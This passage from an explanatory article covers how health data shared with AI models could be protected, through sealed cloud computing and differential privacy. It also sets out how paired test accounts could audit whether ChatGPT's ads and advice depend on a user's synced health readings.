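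Apple announced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Google followed with Private AI Compute in 2025, and Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. The services differ in hardware and in how much outsiders can inspect. Apple publishes its server software so that researchers can examine it. OpenAI's published descriptions of Health don't mention an equivalent.

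This approach could prevent many of the kinds of failure described earlier. An employee couldn't browse the data, and a programmer couldn't add a connection to an ad system without changing the fingerprint. A wrong setting like Blue Shield's would also show up, but only if the fingerprint covered the settings as well as the program.

The fingerprint identifies the program that ran but doesn't show whether it is harmless. If the published code included a line that sent each conversation's topic to the ad system, the phone's check would still succeed, so someone has to review the code for such problems. The protection also ends when data leaves the sealed area. If the service stored Dana's replies in an ordinary chat history, other systems could read them.

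In 2025 several university teams also defeated the hardware protection on widely used server chips with inexpensive equipment, though they needed physical access to the machine. Chipmakers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand such attacks. This matters more here than in most uses because the company Dana wants to restrain, or its cloud provider, controls the building that houses the servers. Still, tampering with a server takes deliberate effort, and most known cases of companies breaking promises about health data involved ordinary tracking code and settings.

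### Limiting one person's effect on a model

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee for data that many people contribute, such as training data. Imagine that a company trains a model twice, once with Dana's data (D₁) and once without it (D₂). Training includes random steps, so each run could produce many different models. Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025), in *Aim High, Stay Private*, give the usual definition. A training method M is differentially private if, for any set of outcomes S,

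P(M(D₁) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) in S) + δ,

and the same holds with D₁ and D₂ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the probabilities may be, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for rare exceptions. When both are zero, the probabilities are equal, which is noninterference for Dana's data. Because the rule protects everyone in turn, the model would then learn nothing from anybody. A useful model needs an ε above zero.

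With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without Dana's data had a 1 percent chance of completing some sentence with her diagnosis, one trained with it could have a chance of up to 7.4 percent. Someone who was 50 percent sure the company had trained on her data could become at most 88 percent sure, since 7.4 / (7.4 + 1) ≈ 0.88. These are upper limits, and the real effect is usually much smaller. Still, ε = 2 counts as strong protection, and it falls far short of guaranteeing that her data has no effect on the model.

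In practice, engineers alter the training step described earlier, in which software averages the change computed from each example. They first shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no example can push too hard, and then add random noise:

new θ = θ − η × (shrunk g₁ + … + shrunk g_N + noise) / N.

The noise matters less as N grows. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an openly released model with one billion parameters, averaging over about 518,000 examples at each of 100,000 steps. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the result satisfies ε ≤ 2 with δ of about one in nine billion.

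That guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), roughly 750 English words, rather than all of one person's data. If Dana's conversations filled ten sequences, their combined limit would be ε = 20. Because e^20 is about 485 million, that limit rules out practically nothing. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. A company training on health chats would need a guarantee for each user, which takes more noise or far more users.

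The measured results are better than this worst case suggests. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorized continuations, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorized some text. However, the privacy protection lowered the model's quality. The table gives scores in percent on three standard tests for VaultGemma, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

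| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size | GPT-2, slightly larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 52 | 71 | 51 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39 | 61 | 48 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11 | 40 | 6 |

Sinha and colleagues put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Companies could instead apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning a finished model on health chats, but this also lowers performance. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model's score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 80 percent to 48 percent at ε = 8 and to 46 percent at the stricter ε = 3. Guessing would score about 33 percent. Larger models may lose less.

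Differential privacy poses a problem for health assistants because it stops a model from learning things that few examples contain. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on new Wikipedia articles and had it write about their subjects. On AI topics, about 38 percent of its claims were correct after ordinary training and 32 percent after differentially private training at ε = 8, which was no better than a model that had never seen the articles. The private models also tended to invent facts rather than leave them out, and they learned facts only if those facts recurred several times. A privately trained health assistant would therefore probably be least useful to people with rare diseases.

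The tradeoff between privacy and usefulness looks better for sharing data with researchers. Ghasemizade and colleagues studied sleep and heart readings from smart rings worn by roughly 600 students and showed that simple matching could re-identify participants in the de-identified data. They then used differential privacy to produce artificial records, which kept most of the patterns researchers needed at ε = 5. A company could share artificial records made this way from watch readings, instead of copies of the real readings with names removed.

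Differential privacy hides one person's contribution to a result computed from many people's data. It does not block the other routes, because a saved note in Dana's chat affects her replies directly and an ad chosen for her is supposed to depend on her. It also preserves group patterns, so a diabetes detector trained with it on other people's watch data would still work on Dana.

### What an auditor could test today

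Outsiders can't prove noninterference, but they can measure how far a service departs from it. The most direct method is the paired-account test proposed earlier for ads, using accounts that differ in their connected health data instead of in what they discuss. ChatGPT is a good candidate because free accounts in the United States have both ads and Health.

Clinic records are hard to fake because the user has to log in to a real patient portal. Phone data is easier to fake, since Apple Health accepts readings that its user types in and Android's Health Connect accepts them from other apps. An auditor could put three months of high blood sugar readings on one phone and normal readings on another, then connect both to ChatGPT. OpenAI also lets users add conditions and medications to a Health profile by hand, but its ad promise covers only synced data, so a test of the promise should use the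 synced readings.

Each pair would ask the same questions at the same times and from the same place. By changing the settings, the auditor could find out which route the information takes:

- With health access set to "Always ask" and every request refused, any difference in ads would suggest that the ad system used synced data, which OpenAI has promised it won't do.
- With access allowed but memory and ad personalization off, a difference would point to the current conversation.
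- With everything on, any further difference would point to past chats and memory.

The auditor would also need pairs with identical records, to see how much ads vary by chance.

A large effect would be fairly easy to detect. Detecting the invented gap between 9.5 and 18.5 percent would take about 230 ads in each group, roughly half as many as the earlier test needed. The prompts should come from many accounts, because ads shown to one account tend to resemble each other.

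Finding no difference is harder to interpret. If both groups saw diet ads 10 percent of the time in 1,000 ads each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.6 points either way, so the audit could miss a smaller effect. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 28,000 ads per group. The auditor might also count the wrong kind of ad and miss a difference in, say, life insurance ads.

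The same accounts could be used to test ChatGPT's advice. An auditor could ask ChatGPT many times from each account whether to leave an office job and open a café, and count how often it recommends staying. This would test the live product, with its current filters and instructions, whereas the memory experiments described earlier used invented notes and mostly older models.

Comparing paired accounts cannot show whether health data was used in training, because both accounts use the same model. Ghasemizade and colleagues could measure the effect of one participant's data by repeatedly generating artificial records from their student data with and without that participant. That is impractical for a large assistant. An outsider could plant invented patients only by chatting about them with the training setting on. If later models showed no trace of the patients, the company might not have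 selected those chats for training.

To check that route, an auditor needs internal access, like the access the European Commission's trustee has to Google's systems under the Fitbit decision. With it, the auditor could check which conversations entered a training set and which data the ad system reads. To make its claims more credible, a company could also give outside researchers test accounts with invented clinic records, so they could check the synced lab results as well as the phone readings.
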